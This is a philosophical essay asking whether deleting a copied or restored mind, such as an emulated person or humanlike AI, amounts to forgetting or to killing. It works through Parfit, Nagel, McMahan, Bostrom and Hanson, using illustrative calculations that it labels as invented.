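Parfit's pill erases half an hour and Bob's blackout a couple of hours. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, considers gaps of months and years. He imagines two AI persons, Shriya and Alaleh, and stipulates that they are conscious and have ordinary human emotions. Each pays for an expensive backup once a year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later Shriya-2 arrives, with a mind restored from a backup made five months earlier. To Shriya-2, it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. Alaleh tells her about the main events she missed, and she has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to dying in a video game and going back to the last save point.

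He then considers older backups. If Shriya was 35 and hadn't been able to afford a backup for ten years, the restored woman would be 25. If her last backup dated from when she was five, losing her would be much more like an ordinary death, because the child would probably grow into a very different person. He asks whether this makes death a matter of degree.

He thinks there is something to mourn even when the gap is only five months, though he wonders whether that part of a life has been lost or only forgotten. One reader of the post replied that Alaleh should obviously mourn, since people mourn broken mugs and wasted afternoons. With a five-month-old backup, Alaleh gets back someone who knows her but has missed a summer. If the two had met eight years before the accident, a ten-year-old backup would bring back a younger woman who had never heard of Alaleh. So the length of the gap matters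 to Alaleh mainly because of what happened during it.

The lost years may also have been bad ones. In another variation, Shriya-2 becomes severely depressed and ends her life, hoping that a Shriya-3 restored from an earlier backup will have a happier life. Shriya-3 would have no memories of the depression, but she would also lack whatever Shriya-2 had learned about its causes. Unless someone warned her, she might make the same mistakes.

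Schwitzgebel asks which of Shriya's obligations pass to her successor, Shriya-2. In July, after the backup, Shriya promised to give lectures in China. Shriya-2 doesn't remember the promise and dreads going. He suggests she should perhaps keep the promise if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if she is now a child. He also asks whether she should accept a Nobel Prize for work Shriya did after the backup, or go to prison for a crime Shriya committed in July.

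He gives Shriya-2 a defence against responsibility for the crime. If someone had installed the March backup in a second body straight away, that second Shriya would have lived her own life since March and would not be responsible for what the other Shriya did in July. The actual case differs only in that the installation came later.

Like Pruss, Shriya-2 moves one branch to another time and claims that nothing important has changed. If her defence works for crime, it also means that she doesn't owe anyone lectures in China or deserve the prize, because a second Shriya who had lived separately since March wouldn't owe the lectures or have earned the prize. This conflicts with the suggestion that she should perhaps keep a promise from five months ago.

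One way to resolve the conflict is to treat Shriya-2 as an heir. She receives Shriya's possessions, and an estate normally has to pay the dead person's debts before the heirs receive what is left. She may therefore owe the organisers something even though she promised them nothing. This would explain why the age of the backup matters more for some promises than for others. Without the last five years of her career, Shriya-2 might be unable to give the lectures, but she could still return an advance. Her defence against the criminal charge would still hold, because heirs do not go to prison for a dead person's crimes.

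Hanson's essay in Extropy suggests that the law could instead hold every copy responsible for what any one of them does, a rule he calls workable but perhaps not the best. Where the punishment was a fine, copies of the same person could insure themselves against one another's offences. The rule would compensate people to whom a deleted copy owed money, but it would not help a colleague who needed something only that copy knew.

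### A restored person and a surviving original

Shriya-2 returns to a life that nobody else is living. Her home is still there, and she wants to go on with the relationship and the work she remembers. Mara's original has had her own job, friends and promises since the split, and could take over the copy's life only by neglecting her own. She also has less reason to keep the copy's promises than Shriya-2 has to keep the other Shriya's, unless she takes the copy's money as well.

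For people who knew Mara before the split, deleting the copy after ten years takes away less than losing the only Mara and restoring her from a ten-year-old backup would. Her sister can still talk to the original, who remembers the last ten years of phone calls, visits and arguments. A Mara restored from the backup would remember none of them. But for people who met only the copy, the original is no better a replacement than the restored Mara would be. The original doesn't know them either, and she already has other friends.

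Shriya-2 also notices a gap, because it is August and she has a summer to catch up on. The original notices nothing when the employer deletes the copy. She hasn't forgotten the copy's ten years, because she never had memories of them. The deletion is like forgetting only if the copy and the original are parts of a single life, which is much harder to believe after ten years apart than after an evening.

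Frequent backups of the copy would reduce all these losses, and Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a backup at least every five minutes of subjective time.

### What the copy acquires, and who else loses it

According to Parfit, what people value in themselves and others includes whom and what they love, their ambitions, achievements, commitments, emotions and memories. The copy shares all of these with the original at first, then acquires new ones, some kinds faster than others. The times in the table are rough guesses for a copy who lives at human speed.

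| What the copy acquires | How soon | Could she pass it on to the original? | Who else might lose something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences | Seconds | Only by describing them | Usually nobody |
| Knowledge and decisions | Minutes or days | Mostly, in a letter | Anyone who needed them |
| Promises | The first day | If the original agrees to keep them | The people she promised |
| Skills | Weeks or years | No, the original would have to practise | Employers, customers and pupils |
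| Friendships | Weeks or years | No, though she could introduce them | The friends |
| Dependants | Months or years | Only the duty to look after them | The dependants |

A letter like the one under Parfit's razor could save much of what the copy acquires early on. With ten minutes' warning at the end of Monday, she could write down what she had found out, what she had decided and whom she had promised to help. The original would then know these things without remembering how she learned them, just as Shriya-2 knows about the summer from Alaleh. After ten seconds the copy would have no time to write, but also almost nothing to write down. After ten years she could not teach the original her trade even in several volumes, because a skill takes practice, which is why Shriya-2 had to repeat the knitting course.

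How much the copy's new friends lose when she is deleted depends partly on whether she or the original kept the old friends. In one example in Extropy, Hanson supposes that the original keeps everything that only one person can have, such as a painting, a job or a spouse, and the copy starts from scratch. The copy then has to build a new social life, and within a few years most of the people closest to her may never have met the original.

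Parfit remarks that if his Replica took over from the dying man, the man's friends and relatives might not even know that he was someone else. This is possible because the Replica remembers them all. Someone who had been friends with Mara's copy for nine years would discover within a minute that the original didn't recognise her or know her name. The original might be friendly and have the same sense of humour, and the two might even become close, but they would have to build the friendship from the beginning.

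A child the copy had raised would lose more. The original might agree to take the child in, and she could be better suited to it than a stranger because she remembers the mother's childhood and shares some of her character. But she wouldn't have spent years caring for the child or know what frightens her. The child would have to get used to a woman who looked and sounded like her mother but had no memory of her.

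The losses to other people don't always grow with time. If the copy is a surgeon and her employer deletes her an hour after the split, in the middle of an operation, the patient could die. Deleting a copy who has worked alone for ten years may affect nobody else, although she has as many years of unshared life as a copy who spent that time with a large family. Some of these losses are easy to repair. If the copy promised to help a colleague on Thursday, the employer could make another copy of Mara and give her a note about the promise. The deleted copy's friend or child wouldn't accept another copy so readily.

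A long-lived copy also leaves more behind in other people. Parfit took comfort that after his death there would still be memories of his life, thoughts influenced by his own, and things done on his advice. A copy who has had pupils and friends leaves many such traces, while one who ran for ten seconds leaves none. A later deletion can therefore destroy more of the copy's life and still leave more traces of her.

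### Forgetting ten years

After one evening, comparing deletion with forgetting is fairly accurate, since the copy has made no new friends, she could save her most useful thoughts in a letter, and an ordinary blackout would leave few traces of the evening anyway. After ten years the comparison is no longer reassuring, because forgetting that much would be far worse for an ordinary person than a blackout. A woman of 35 who woke up with no memory of anything since she was 25 might not recognise her husband or her children, and she might be unable to do her job. Hanson was also considering short gaps when he wrote in Extropy that emulated soldiers needn't fear death, since he meant soldiers who had recently made a backup.

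The copy would also lose more through deletion than this woman loses through amnesia. Her husband and children still have her, and they can tell her about the years she has lost. She may relearn her work faster than a beginner, and some of her memories may return. None of this could happen to the copy after deletion, because she would no longer exist.

Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, holds that a new person replaces him at every moment. The man he was ten years ago feels to him like a different person whose memories he happens to have. He cares about his future selves because they will continue his relationships and projects. If someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting.

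Karnofsky says he minds death mostly because it ends the stories, projects and relationships he is part of. On this view, almost nothing is lost when a ten-second copy is deleted, because the original continues every relationship and project the copy had. But a ten-year copy has relationships and projects that began after the split, and the original continues none of those, so Karnofsky's reasons for staying calm about the early deletion also give him reason to mind the late one.

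Deleting a copy differs from losing a past self over ten years, which everybody does and hardly anyone mourns. Much of the 25-year-old Shriya has gone by the time she is 35, but she changed gradually, and many of her plans either succeeded or gave way to others that she preferred. When the employer deletes the copy, the copy's friendships and plans stop without leading to anything else in her life.

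The amount of lost experience can't explain why the late deletion seems so much worse. In his talk, Hanson describes an emulated plumber who has a thousand copies every day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. In a month, about 30,000 copies end this way, after living a total of about 60,000 hours. That is slightly more than the roughly 58,000 waking hours Mara's ten-year copy has lived since her split.

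Each of the plumber's copies loses no more than a forgotten evening. None has had time to learn another trade or bring up a child, because the same person has to remember yesterday and carry on from it to do those things. If unshared life is all that deletion destroys, deleting Mara's copy after ten years is much worse than deleting all 30,000 plumbers, even though the total hours are about the same. Anyone who thinks deleting the plumbers is at least as bad must think that each of them lost something besides his two hours, such as the years he might have lived.

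## The copy's own future, which may be lost in full from the first second

Each of Hanson's plumbers lived two hours that nobody else shared, but each could also have lived longer. If the plumber who continues to the next day has forty good years ahead of him, each copy deleted that evening could have had about as many, provided somebody paid for the hardware. Comparing deletion with forgetting leaves those years out, because someone who forgets an evening still has the rest of her life ahead of her.

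### What a death takes away

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) argued that if death is bad for the person who dies, it is bad only because it deprives her of the life she would otherwise have had. On his view, being dead is not itself unpleasant, so Shakespeare has not suffered more than Proust by being dead for longer. Nagel also thought that few people would see a frozen sleep of three hundred years as a misfortune in itself if they then woke up and lived out their usual number of years. Mara's copy might likewise lose her friends and everything familiar during a three-century pause, but she would still have her future.

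Philosophers call this the *deprivation account*, and Bradley (2020), in *How Bad Is Death?*, suggests that it might count as the received view. It compares two ways things could go. In Fred Feldman's version, as Bergstrom (2014) describes it, the value of a possible world for a person is everything in it that is good for her minus everything that is bad for her. Bradley (2009), in *Well-being and death*, holds that pleasure is what makes a life go well. Luper (2009), in a review of that book also titled *Well-being and Death*, gives the rule that an event is bad for someone to the extent that the actual world is worth less to her than the closest possible world in which the event does not happen.

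Suppose the employer deletes Mara's copy ten seconds after the split. What has happened to her by then is the same whether or not she is deleted, so her loss is the future she would have had, say forty good years. A copy who has run for a year and has the same forty years ahead of her loses just as much. Emulations need not age, so the older copy could have as long left. Bradley points out that on the deprivation account, how bad a death is need not depend on how good the earlier life was. It need not depend on how long that life was either. If the copy's future would have contained more bad than good, deletion would spare her that.

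The copy may feel nothing when she is deleted and never know about it. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm anyone, because by the time it comes there is nobody left to harm. In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan (1988) argues that death is bad because of the future goods it removes, so he has to answer Epicurus. He imagines a man on holiday on a remote island. On Friday the man's life's work collapses at home. The news would reach him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. Most people would say he suffered a misfortune on Friday, although he never knew about it. McMahan adds that it's hard to believe the misfortune would vanish if the collapse had come just after the man's death instead of just before. If he is right, a person can suffer a loss that they never notice and that happens after they no longer exist.

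Someone has to exist to suffer the loss, though. Nagel says that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for Beethoven or for the world, but it was no misfortune for the children he never had. So nobody loses anything if Mara's employer decides not to copy her, but if he makes the copy and deletes it ten seconds later, the copy loses the forty years ahead of her.

### The copy's ties to her future

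This jump from no loss to forty years may seem a good reason to reject the deprivation account. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan raises a similar objection about the start of ordinary lives. He thinks that people begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably near the 28th week after conception. If a death is as bad as the amount of good life it removes, the worst possible death is one just after that point, because nobody older has as much life ahead. McMahan finds this implausible because a teenager who dies seems to suffer a greater misfortune. He makes the same objection to the Global Burden of Disease study, which counts lost life from birth. Its method implies that saving some very premature infants should come before saving a larger number of ten-year-olds.

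McMahan's alternative, set out in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, measures a person's *time-relative interest* in going on living. An interest here is a stake in something, not a conscious wish for it. The strength of her stake in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and how strong the ties are between her now and herself when it comes. These ties include psychological connectedness and continuity, as well as continuity of the capacity for consciousness, which could survive the erasure of all her memories and her whole character. That last tie alone would give her reason to fear torture immediately after the erasure, but little reason to look forward to pleasures decades later. A fetus has hardly any other ties to its adult life, so the life it loses is much like somebody else's.

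The fetus has a small stake in its future because it has almost no psychology yet. Ten seconds after the split, the copy of Mara is even newer, but she has an adult's memories, a short temper and plans for the evening, and she would still have most of these next week. Her ties to the coming years are therefore those of a grown woman.

At the invented rate used earlier, a person keeps 99.9 per cent of their remaining direct links each day. If each day of the forty years counts only in proportion to the links that would still hold by then, the total is roughly 1,000 full days, or 2.7 years. McMahan also counts continuity, which fades less, so his own figure would be higher. But the result is the same for a copy ten seconds old, a copy a year old and any other adult whose links fade at that rate. Weighting the future by present ties makes all these deaths less bad than a simple count of years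 would, but it does not make the early deletion less bad than the late one.

The copy's newness also cannot explain why deleting it early would matter less. *Delayed Fission and the Standard Psychological View of Personal Identity* (Yi, 2013) treats as standard the view that a split replaces one person with two new ones. On that view, the original is exactly as new as the copy. If people only ten seconds old had little to lose, the employer could delete both at ten seconds past nine and do little harm, yet no one would be left who remembered being Mara. The early deletion must therefore seem trivial because the original survives.

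McMahan allows that death can be bad in other ways, for example by affecting the meaning and value of the life before it. Here the time since the split does matter. If a copy trains for ten years and is deleted before she can start the work, much of her effort may have been wasted, whereas the ten-second copy has not had time to prepare for anything of her own.

### Whether the original's future is also the copy's

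Parfit argues that psychological connections are what people have reason to care about in their futures, even if those connections run through a machine instead of the same brain. A few seconds after the split, the original's future fits the copy's memories and plans almost as well as the copy's own future would. Nagel remarks that one person's possible lives can diverge from a common beginning. At nine o'clock Mara had at least two such lives before her, and the split made both real. The copy could see her deletion as the end of one of these lives while the other goes on.

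Neither the copy nor the original is a later stage of the other. *Fission, sameness, and survival* uses the name *interbranch survival* for the claim that Parfit's relation R holds between them anyway. If it does, the copy survives to some degree in the original after she is deleted. But the paper allows that relation R may not be survival in the ordinary sense. If it isn't, this may not comfort the copy, who could agree that relation R connects her to the original and still want ordinary survival.

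McMahan denies that any such tie exists. He counts two mental states as psychologically connected only if both are states of the same functioning brain matter. On his view, if a perfect replica were about to replace him, he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened next, though he might care about the replica for other reasons. So if the original runs on a different machine, nothing in her future belongs to the copy.

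This condition is awkward to apply to software. A data centre might move the copy to new hardware every night, and if each move broke her ties to her future self, she would have no stake in what happens to her next week either. Someone who wants to keep McMahan's approach could treat the running program, rather than the chips, as the counterpart of the brain. The copy would then keep her own future through every move, and the original would remain a separate program with a separate future.

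Pain is a good test of these views. Suppose the copy learns on Monday evening that the original will have a painful operation on Tuesday. If she feels sympathy but no dread, she can't easily claim the original's pleasures as her own. Parfit accepts that he would not fearfully anticipate the pain of a Replica made after his death. He concludes that fear of his own future pain has no basis, since his relation to himself tomorrow is no closer than his relation to the Replica. A copy who reasons this way can consider the original's future as good as hers, but she has to give up much of her ordinary concern about her own future.

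The original can replace the copy much better where the copy's aims are not about herself. Mara wants her sister to have some company, a report to reach a client and her nephew to finish school. The original wants all of this too and will do what she can to achieve it, so these aims survive the early deletion whichever theory of identity is right. A wish to see Lisbon is a less clear case. The original may go there, but the copy won't see it, and Mara formed the wish before the split, when "I" referred to only one person.

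Later, the copy will have attachments that the original's life doesn't include. McMahan describes a woman of 60 who would have achieved more and had better relationships if she had gone to a different university. But that life would not include many of the people she loves, so she can reasonably be glad she did not lead it. He calls this the *Divergent Lives Problem*. It is strongest when the lives would have diverged before birth, and weaker when they would have diverged in adulthood. Still, a copy who has fallen in love during her first year may have little interest in a happier replacement life without that person.

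Counting the original's life as compensation also raises a problem, because the original lives on whether or not the employer deletes the copy. Her forty years therefore appear in both of the worlds that the deprivation account compares. Suppose the copy values the original's future as much as 39 years of her own. The two futures together are then worth 79 years to her if she survives, and the original's alone is worth 39 if she is deleted, so the difference is still 40. To conclude that the loss is small, one must also hold that a second future adds little once there is a first, as a second ticket to the same concert adds little for someone who already has one.

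Things may look this way to Mara before the split. When surgeons transplant both halves of a dying man's brain into new bodies, McMahan calls the result "relevantly like double survival". A man facing this operation might think it nearly as good to have one successor as two. But once both are awake, each has his own future in view, as the ten-second copy already does, so the death of either is more than the loss of a spare successor.

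### Two runs of the same mind

A second future would add nothing if two identical minds shared a single stream of experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks how much experience two brains in exactly the same state produce, leaving aside how many people there are. *Duplication* is the claim that they produce two streams of experience that feel the same, and *Unification* is the claim that they produce only one stream between them.

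Bostrom defends Duplication partly by pointing to the consequences of Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and there would be no moral objection to doing it. The consequences are worse if the universe is infinite, as it may well be. Every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, so Unification would imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure.

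Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. Scientists can normally trust their reading because many more observers get the correct figure than the wrong one. But if Unification is true, all identical experiences count as one, so the correct readings would no longer be in the majority.

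Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping small pieces one by one until all the matter had changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would never notice yourself moving, yet you would end up at the other end of the table. Zuboff inferred that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two brains at every stage, each with its own experience, however we decide which person is where.

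Suppose the employer places Mara and her copy in identical virtual offices and gives them exactly the same inputs, so that they never diverge. On Unification, the second run adds no experience and deleting it removes none, even after ten years. On Duplication, deleting it halves the amount of experience from then on, including any enjoyment the two Maras were getting from their work.

Unification makes deletion harmless only for as long as the two minds would have stayed identical. If the employer was going to give the copy a different job on Tuesday, deleting her on Monday prevents all the experiences from Tuesday onwards that no other Mara would have had. In the main example, the copy begins a separate job almost at once, so nearly all of her forty years would have been different from the original's. Even someone who rejects Bostrom's arguments therefore has little reason to think deleting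 her early loses nothing.

The question of identical runs would still matter to anyone who runs an emulation on two machines for reliability. Bostrom imagines someone slicing a computer lengthwise, wire by wire, and inserting insulation between the halves. He thinks one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to different inputs independently. If the halves pool their results after every elementary step, there is one mind, and removing the spare wiring deletes nobody. If the two machines run separately all day and a technician compares their results in the evening, there are two minds, and switching off the spare ends a stream of experience, even though it never differed from the other. Bostrom thinks unreliable connections between the halves could even produce a fractional quantity of experience.

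The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is also lenient about such deletions, but for a different reason. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Exolymph, he wrote that murder destroys something unique that nobody can recover even in principle. If there are ten copies of an AI program, deleting five of them seems to him "at most like assault". He thinks quantum physics may prevent anyone from copying a human brain exactly, so he does not extend this leniency to killing people. But Mara's employer can copy her at will, so his distinction groups her with the AI program.

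Sonya Mann, who writes the newsletter, asked readers to imagine ten copies of her, all conscious. She thought killing five of them would be obviously wrong, since each is an intelligent mind that wants to live and their similarity does not change that. One reader answered that deleting someone a second after copying her is just like forgetting a second. Mann replied that each of the two would still want to survive. Another reader suggested she might be wrong about this, because people sometimes give up their lives for things they care about, and the existence of a perfect duplicate could be one of them.

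A copy might willingly accept her end because a duplicate survives, but Aaronson's argument depends on how many duplicates are left, whether or not she is willing. Suppose the employer deletes ten identical copies one after another. On that argument, only the tenth deletion would destroy something irreplaceable, because each of the first nine leaves a duplicate running. Yet the tenth copy had no more to lose than the first. The existence of duplicates is a good reason to think that the world has lost little knowledge or skill, but a much weaker reason to think that each deleted copy has lost little.

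### When the employer was going to delete the copy anyway

The copy can lose forty years only if she would otherwise have had them. Suppose the employer always ends task copies at six in the evening but deletes this one at noon. Without the noon deletion, she would have lived until six, so F is six hours, not forty years. Deleting a spur, a copy that ends by the close of a working day, would then cause only a small loss because employers routinely end spurs so soon.

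Ordinary deaths raise the same difficulty when another cause would soon have killed the victim anyway, a problem McMahan's 1988 article discusses. Software makes extreme cases easy to produce. For example, one technician might delete the copy at six o'clock when a second technician would otherwise have deleted her one second later. Neither technician seems to have deprived her of more than a second, yet she has lost the rest of her life.

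The puzzle arises from comparing her actual fate with a world in which only the command to delete her at noon is missing. Without the employer's whole policy of ending copies, she would have carried on. Six hours therefore fairly measures how much worse it is to delete her at noon than at six, but the policy could still deprive her of forty years. An employer who chose the policy cannot reasonably use it to show that she had only six hours to lose. If the hardware had been certain to fail at six and nobody could have moved her in time, she really would have had only six hours left.

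Nagel raised a similar question about old age. People generally regard Keats's death at 24 as tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82, perhaps because they object only to evils beyond what is inevitable. Blindness isn't a misfortune for a mole, since moles are normally blind or nearly so. If copies normally lasted one day, a day might likewise seem to be a copy's natural lifespan.

But Nagel notes that a mole cannot appreciate sight, whereas people already know the goods that death takes from them. Mara's copy remembers decades of life and has plans for more, so she knows these goods as well as anyone. Nagel also asks whether six months of agony before every death would be any less unpleasant for being inevitable, and he sees no reason to treat a deprivation differently. So even if copies naturally had short lives, that could still be a misfortune for each of them.

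Deleting the copy could still be wrong even if F were very small. McMahan gives the example of a person who has at most one day left to live and will spend it in bed. This person has almost no interest in continuing to live, but McMahan thinks killing him would still be seriously wrong because it would fail to respect him as an autonomous person.

### An illustrative calculation

Let s be the share of the copy's lost future that the original's life makes up for. The loss is (1 − s)F. Anyone who agrees with McMahan about replicas will set s at 0, so all of F is lost, while someone who agrees with Parfit and also thinks that a second future adds little to a first will set s close to 1 just after the split.

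As an invented example, if F is 40 years, or about 14,600 days, and s is 0.999 after one day, the loss is 0.001 × 14,600 days, or about 15 days. This is more than the one day the copy has lived apart from the original because that day's divergence makes the original a slightly worse replacement for all 40 years.

The table is based on the assumptions that s starts at 1 and falls each day to 99.9 per cent of its value the day before, and that the copy has forty years ahead of her whenever she is deleted. The forgetting measure counts only the life she has lived since the split.

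| Time since the split | Forgetting | Deprivation, F | Share made good, s | Partial replacement, (1 − s)F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 10 seconds | 40 years | 0.9999999 | about 2.4 minutes |
| One day | 1 day | 40 years | 0.999 | about 15 days |
| One year | 1 year | 40 years | 0.69 | about 12 years |
| Ten years | 10 years | 40 years | 0.03 | about 39 years |

Adding the forgetting column to either of the others would be a mistake. The ten years the copy has already lived remain part of her life even if she is deleted. Deletion does prevent her from using the memories, skills and friendships she gained in those years, but F already includes their future use.

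The last row depends heavily on how fast s falls. After ten years, two Maras probably still share some character traits and many childhood memories. If these keep s at 0.3 or above, the loss after ten years is at most 28 years.

For early deletions, the starting value of s matters much more than its rate of decline. Suppose the original can carry out the copy's aims but can't enjoy life on her behalf, and that enjoyment makes up a fifth of what the copy stands to lose. Then s starts at 0.8, and she loses eight years if she is deleted after ten seconds. Deleting her at the end of the first day instead adds only about 12 days to that loss. Better evidence about how quickly copies diverge would therefore do little to settle how bad the earliest deletions are, because people who disagree about them mostly disagree about the starting value of s.

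A short F changes the comparison too. If the copy had only one more day to live, a loss of 0.001 × F would be 86 seconds, far less than the day she has already lived apart, so the forgetting measure would give the larger loss.

The calculation also changes how Mara's copy compares with those of Hanson's plumber, whose 30,000 deleted copies a month live for two hours each. On the forgetting measure, the plumber's copies together lose about as many waking hours as Mara's ten-year copy does. On the deprivation account, they lose 1.2 million years, because each has forty years ahead of it. Using the table's assumptions, each copy loses about 1.2 days after two hours of divergence, or about 100 years in total for the month. Mara's copy, deleted after ten years, loses 39 years on the same measure, so the month's deletions are now the greater loss.

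But this total counts the one surviving plumber 30,000 times, as a nearly complete replacement for each deleted copy. That is reasonable for the aims they all share. If every copy wants to see his daughter married, one father at the wedding may be enough for all of them. But the survivor can't replace the others' enjoyment in the same way, because each of the 30,000 could have enjoyed a separate life, and he will enjoy only his own.

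## Whether any point in time turns deletion into killing

Someone may think that deleting one of the plumber's copies after a two-hour job does little harm, but that deleting Mara's copy after ten years would be killing her. Killing here means ending a person's life, as a murderer does, and not just erasing part of it, as a drug might erase the memory of an evening. Anyone who believes both seems to need a point between two hours and ten years at which deletion becomes killing.

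Suppose the employer could delete the copy at any second after nine o'clock on Monday. A short argument seems to show that he would never kill anyone:

- *Start:* Deleting the copy one second after the split kills nobody.
- *Step:* If deleting her after some number of seconds kills nobody, deleting her one second later kills nobody either.
- *Conclusion:* Deleting her after ten years, or about 315 million seconds, kills nobody.

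If deleting a copy at the moment of the split is not killing, and one more second never makes the difference, then deleting her is not killing however long she has existed. But after ten years she has a trade and friends that the original has never had, and it is hard to deny that she is a distinct person. The argument also works in reverse. If deleting her after ten years is killing, and one second less never makes the difference, then deleting her after one second is killing too.

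Parfit thought that if a man is about to die and his Replica was created ten seconds or ten minutes ago, the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. If the two have lived apart for forty years, he agreed that the man's prospect is better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as survival. He did not say where between ten minutes and forty years the change comes. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, finds this difference between short and long overlaps somewhat arbitrary. The difference is less arbitrary if the prospect worsens gradually.

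People who think the copy loses her whole future from the first second reject Start. People who think deletion can't kill anyone while the original survives accept the conclusion, so they must treat deleting the copy ten years after the split as a very large loss of memory. Everyone else has to dispute Step. They can name an event that makes one second special, or say that such a second exists but nobody can discover it. They can say that for some stretch of time there is no right answer about whether deletion kills, or that people have to choose where to draw the line. Or they can deny that deletion must be either harmless or a killing, and hold that each second makes it slightly worse.

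### Events that might mark the line

The table lists some events that might separate harmless deletion from killing. The times assume that Mara's copy lives at human speed.

| Proposed line | What it tracks | When Mara's copy reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| First differing experience | Whether the two minds still match | Within the first second |
| First lasting memory | Whether any of her separate life would stay with her | Probably within minutes or hours |
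| First night's sleep | Whether she has carried one day into the next | Monday night |
| First changed value | Whether she cares about different things | After one conversation, or after years |
| First relationship or project of her own | Whether deletion ends something the original has no part in | A project perhaps on Monday, a friendship after some weeks |
| First objection to being ended | What she wants for herself | When she learns of the plan, or never |
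| Loss of half the direct links | How much of the shared past both still carry | After about one or two years, on invented figures |

The first differing experience might be a lamp that looks slightly greener than the one in the original's office. After that the two minds no longer match, but they were already two minds, just as two identical billiard balls are two balls. If the employer kept both Maras in identical rooms for ten years, their experiences would not differ in that time, yet on Bostrom's view deleting one would still end a stream of experience. And for people who care about how much the two differ, a slightly greener lamp is far too small a difference to turn deletion into killing.

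The formation of a first lasting memory is a better candidate for the point at which deletion becomes killing. Parfit mentions that people never remember their last few experiences before a blow knocks them unconscious, so a copy deleted after ten seconds loses experiences that anyone might lose that way. Once a lasting memory has formed, deletion takes away something the copy would have kept. But some people with brain damage can hardly form new lasting memories, and ending one of their lives is still killing. A copy with the same damage could live for ten years without reaching that point.

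The first night's sleep is easier to date, and most of Hanson's spurs would end before it. Parfit takes from Nagel the idea of a *day-person*, who exists only for as long as one unbroken stream of consciousness lasts, and so dies on falling asleep. Parfit thinks this concept divides lives in unimportant places, because sleep does not break psychological continuity. If falling asleep does not end a person, it is hard to see how waking up could create one. Suppose one copy stays awake for forty hours to look after an injured colleague, and another sleeps for an hour after lunch. If sleep were the threshold, only deleting the second would be killing, even though the first has much more unshared life.

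Values seem closer to what makes someone the person she is. Still, Parfit imagines hypnosis removing his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to his earlier self, but he might welcome the change. If Mara's copy loses her taste for cigarettes, she hardly becomes a new person whom the employer would now kill by deleting her. A religious conversion is a more plausible threshold, but many copies would live for ten years without one. The original might also be the one who converts, and their values would then differ even though the copy's had not changed. That could make deleting the copy worse, but only because the original had become a poorer replacement for her.

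One possible line is the copy's first relationship or project of its own. This fits Karnofsky's reasons for minding death, since from then on deletion ends something that the original does not continue. But a copy who spent ten years alone and made no plans would never reach this line, even though killing a human hermit is murder. Relationships also have no exact beginning. A colleague does not become a friend at any particular second, so the one-second argument applies to friendship too. Parfit describes a couple who know that they love each other but are perplexed when they ask whether they are still in love.

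Others can record the copy's first objection to being deleted, but its timing depends on what people tell her. An employer who hid his plan to delete her could prevent her from objecting for ten years, while one who announced it might hear an objection almost immediately. An objection may give the employer a reason to stop, which is a matter of consent, but its absence cannot show that there was nobody to kill, since someone murdered in her sleep never objects either.

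### Half the usual links

Parfit counts connectedness as strong when at least half the usual day-to-day links hold. He claimed only that half is enough, and he thought nobody could plausibly define precisely how many links a person needs to remain the same. The rule therefore sets no exact point at which a person ceases to exist, and someone with 49 per cent of the usual links may still be the same person.

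Even as a rough threshold, half has no obvious importance, an objection Gustafsson cites from Anthony Brueckner. Gustafsson adds that a threshold might make sense in a theory of personal identity, because two people are either identical or not, but makes less sense in a theory of what matters in survival, which should allow for degrees.

The rule is also hard to apply to two minds living side by side, since it compares one day of a life with the next. Mara's copy has enough links to the day before on every day of her ten years, and so does the original, but these links don't show how the two are related to each other. Parfit describes people who reproduce by dividing, all descended from a woman called Eve. Quarta and Septima, on different branches, are each psychologically continuous with Eve but not with each other, because a chain of links between them would have to run back in time to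 Eve and then forward again.

If the chain must run in one direction, the copy and the original are not continuous with each other even one second after the split. If it may run back and then forward, they are still continuous after ten or even fifty years, as long as neither has had a break. Continuity does not end partway through the copy's life on either reading. Parfit's main definitions do not mention order in time, but Gustafsson points out that Parfit requires it elsewhere.

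Gustafsson thinks both readings fail as accounts of what people have reason to care about. He returns to Parfit's sleeping pill and supposes that only memories count as links. If links must run forward, someone who took the pill nearly an hour ago has no links to the person who will wake up tomorrow. That person should then be no more upset to learn that the pill was a fatal poison, which is absurd. If links may also run backwards, two people who come from one divided brain should each care about the other in the special way people care about their own futures. Gustafsson finds this implausible too, especially once they have lived separately for a long time. He concludes that psychological continuity cannot be what matters unless it also involves the continuity of a brain.

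A third possibility is to count the links that both Maras still have from before the split, meaning their memories, plans and traits. Suppose again that each keeps 99.9 per cent of her remaining links every day. If both always lose the same ones, after about 23 months they will share half of the links they had at nine o'clock. If each loses links at random, they will reach half after a little over eleven months. Both dates are uncertain because the rate is invented and because nobody knows whether a fear of dogs, for example, counts as one link or twenty.

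Which links survive matters as well as how many. Parfit thinks it too crude to say that keeping half the usual connections would be about half as good as ordinary survival. He imagines that only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner give his life meaning, and that he is about to fuse with a Wagner-hating Conservative. Even if many other links survived, the result would be a tone-deaf floating voter, which Parfit says might be nearly as bad for him as death.

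A copy with an excellent memory and a steady character is an even harder case for the half rule. After thirty years she might still share 60 per cent of the links she started with with an equally steady original, and she might also have brought up two children. Under the rule she would not yet be distinct, because it measures only how much of the shared past remains, not what she has added since.

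### The spectrum cases

Parfit argued by small steps that even questions about one's own survival may lack an answer. He began with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a surgeon causes a patient pain while removing his memories and making him believe he is Napoleon. The patient seems to have as much reason to fear the pain as he would if his mind were left unchanged, so a person can seemingly survive any psychological change if his brain survives.

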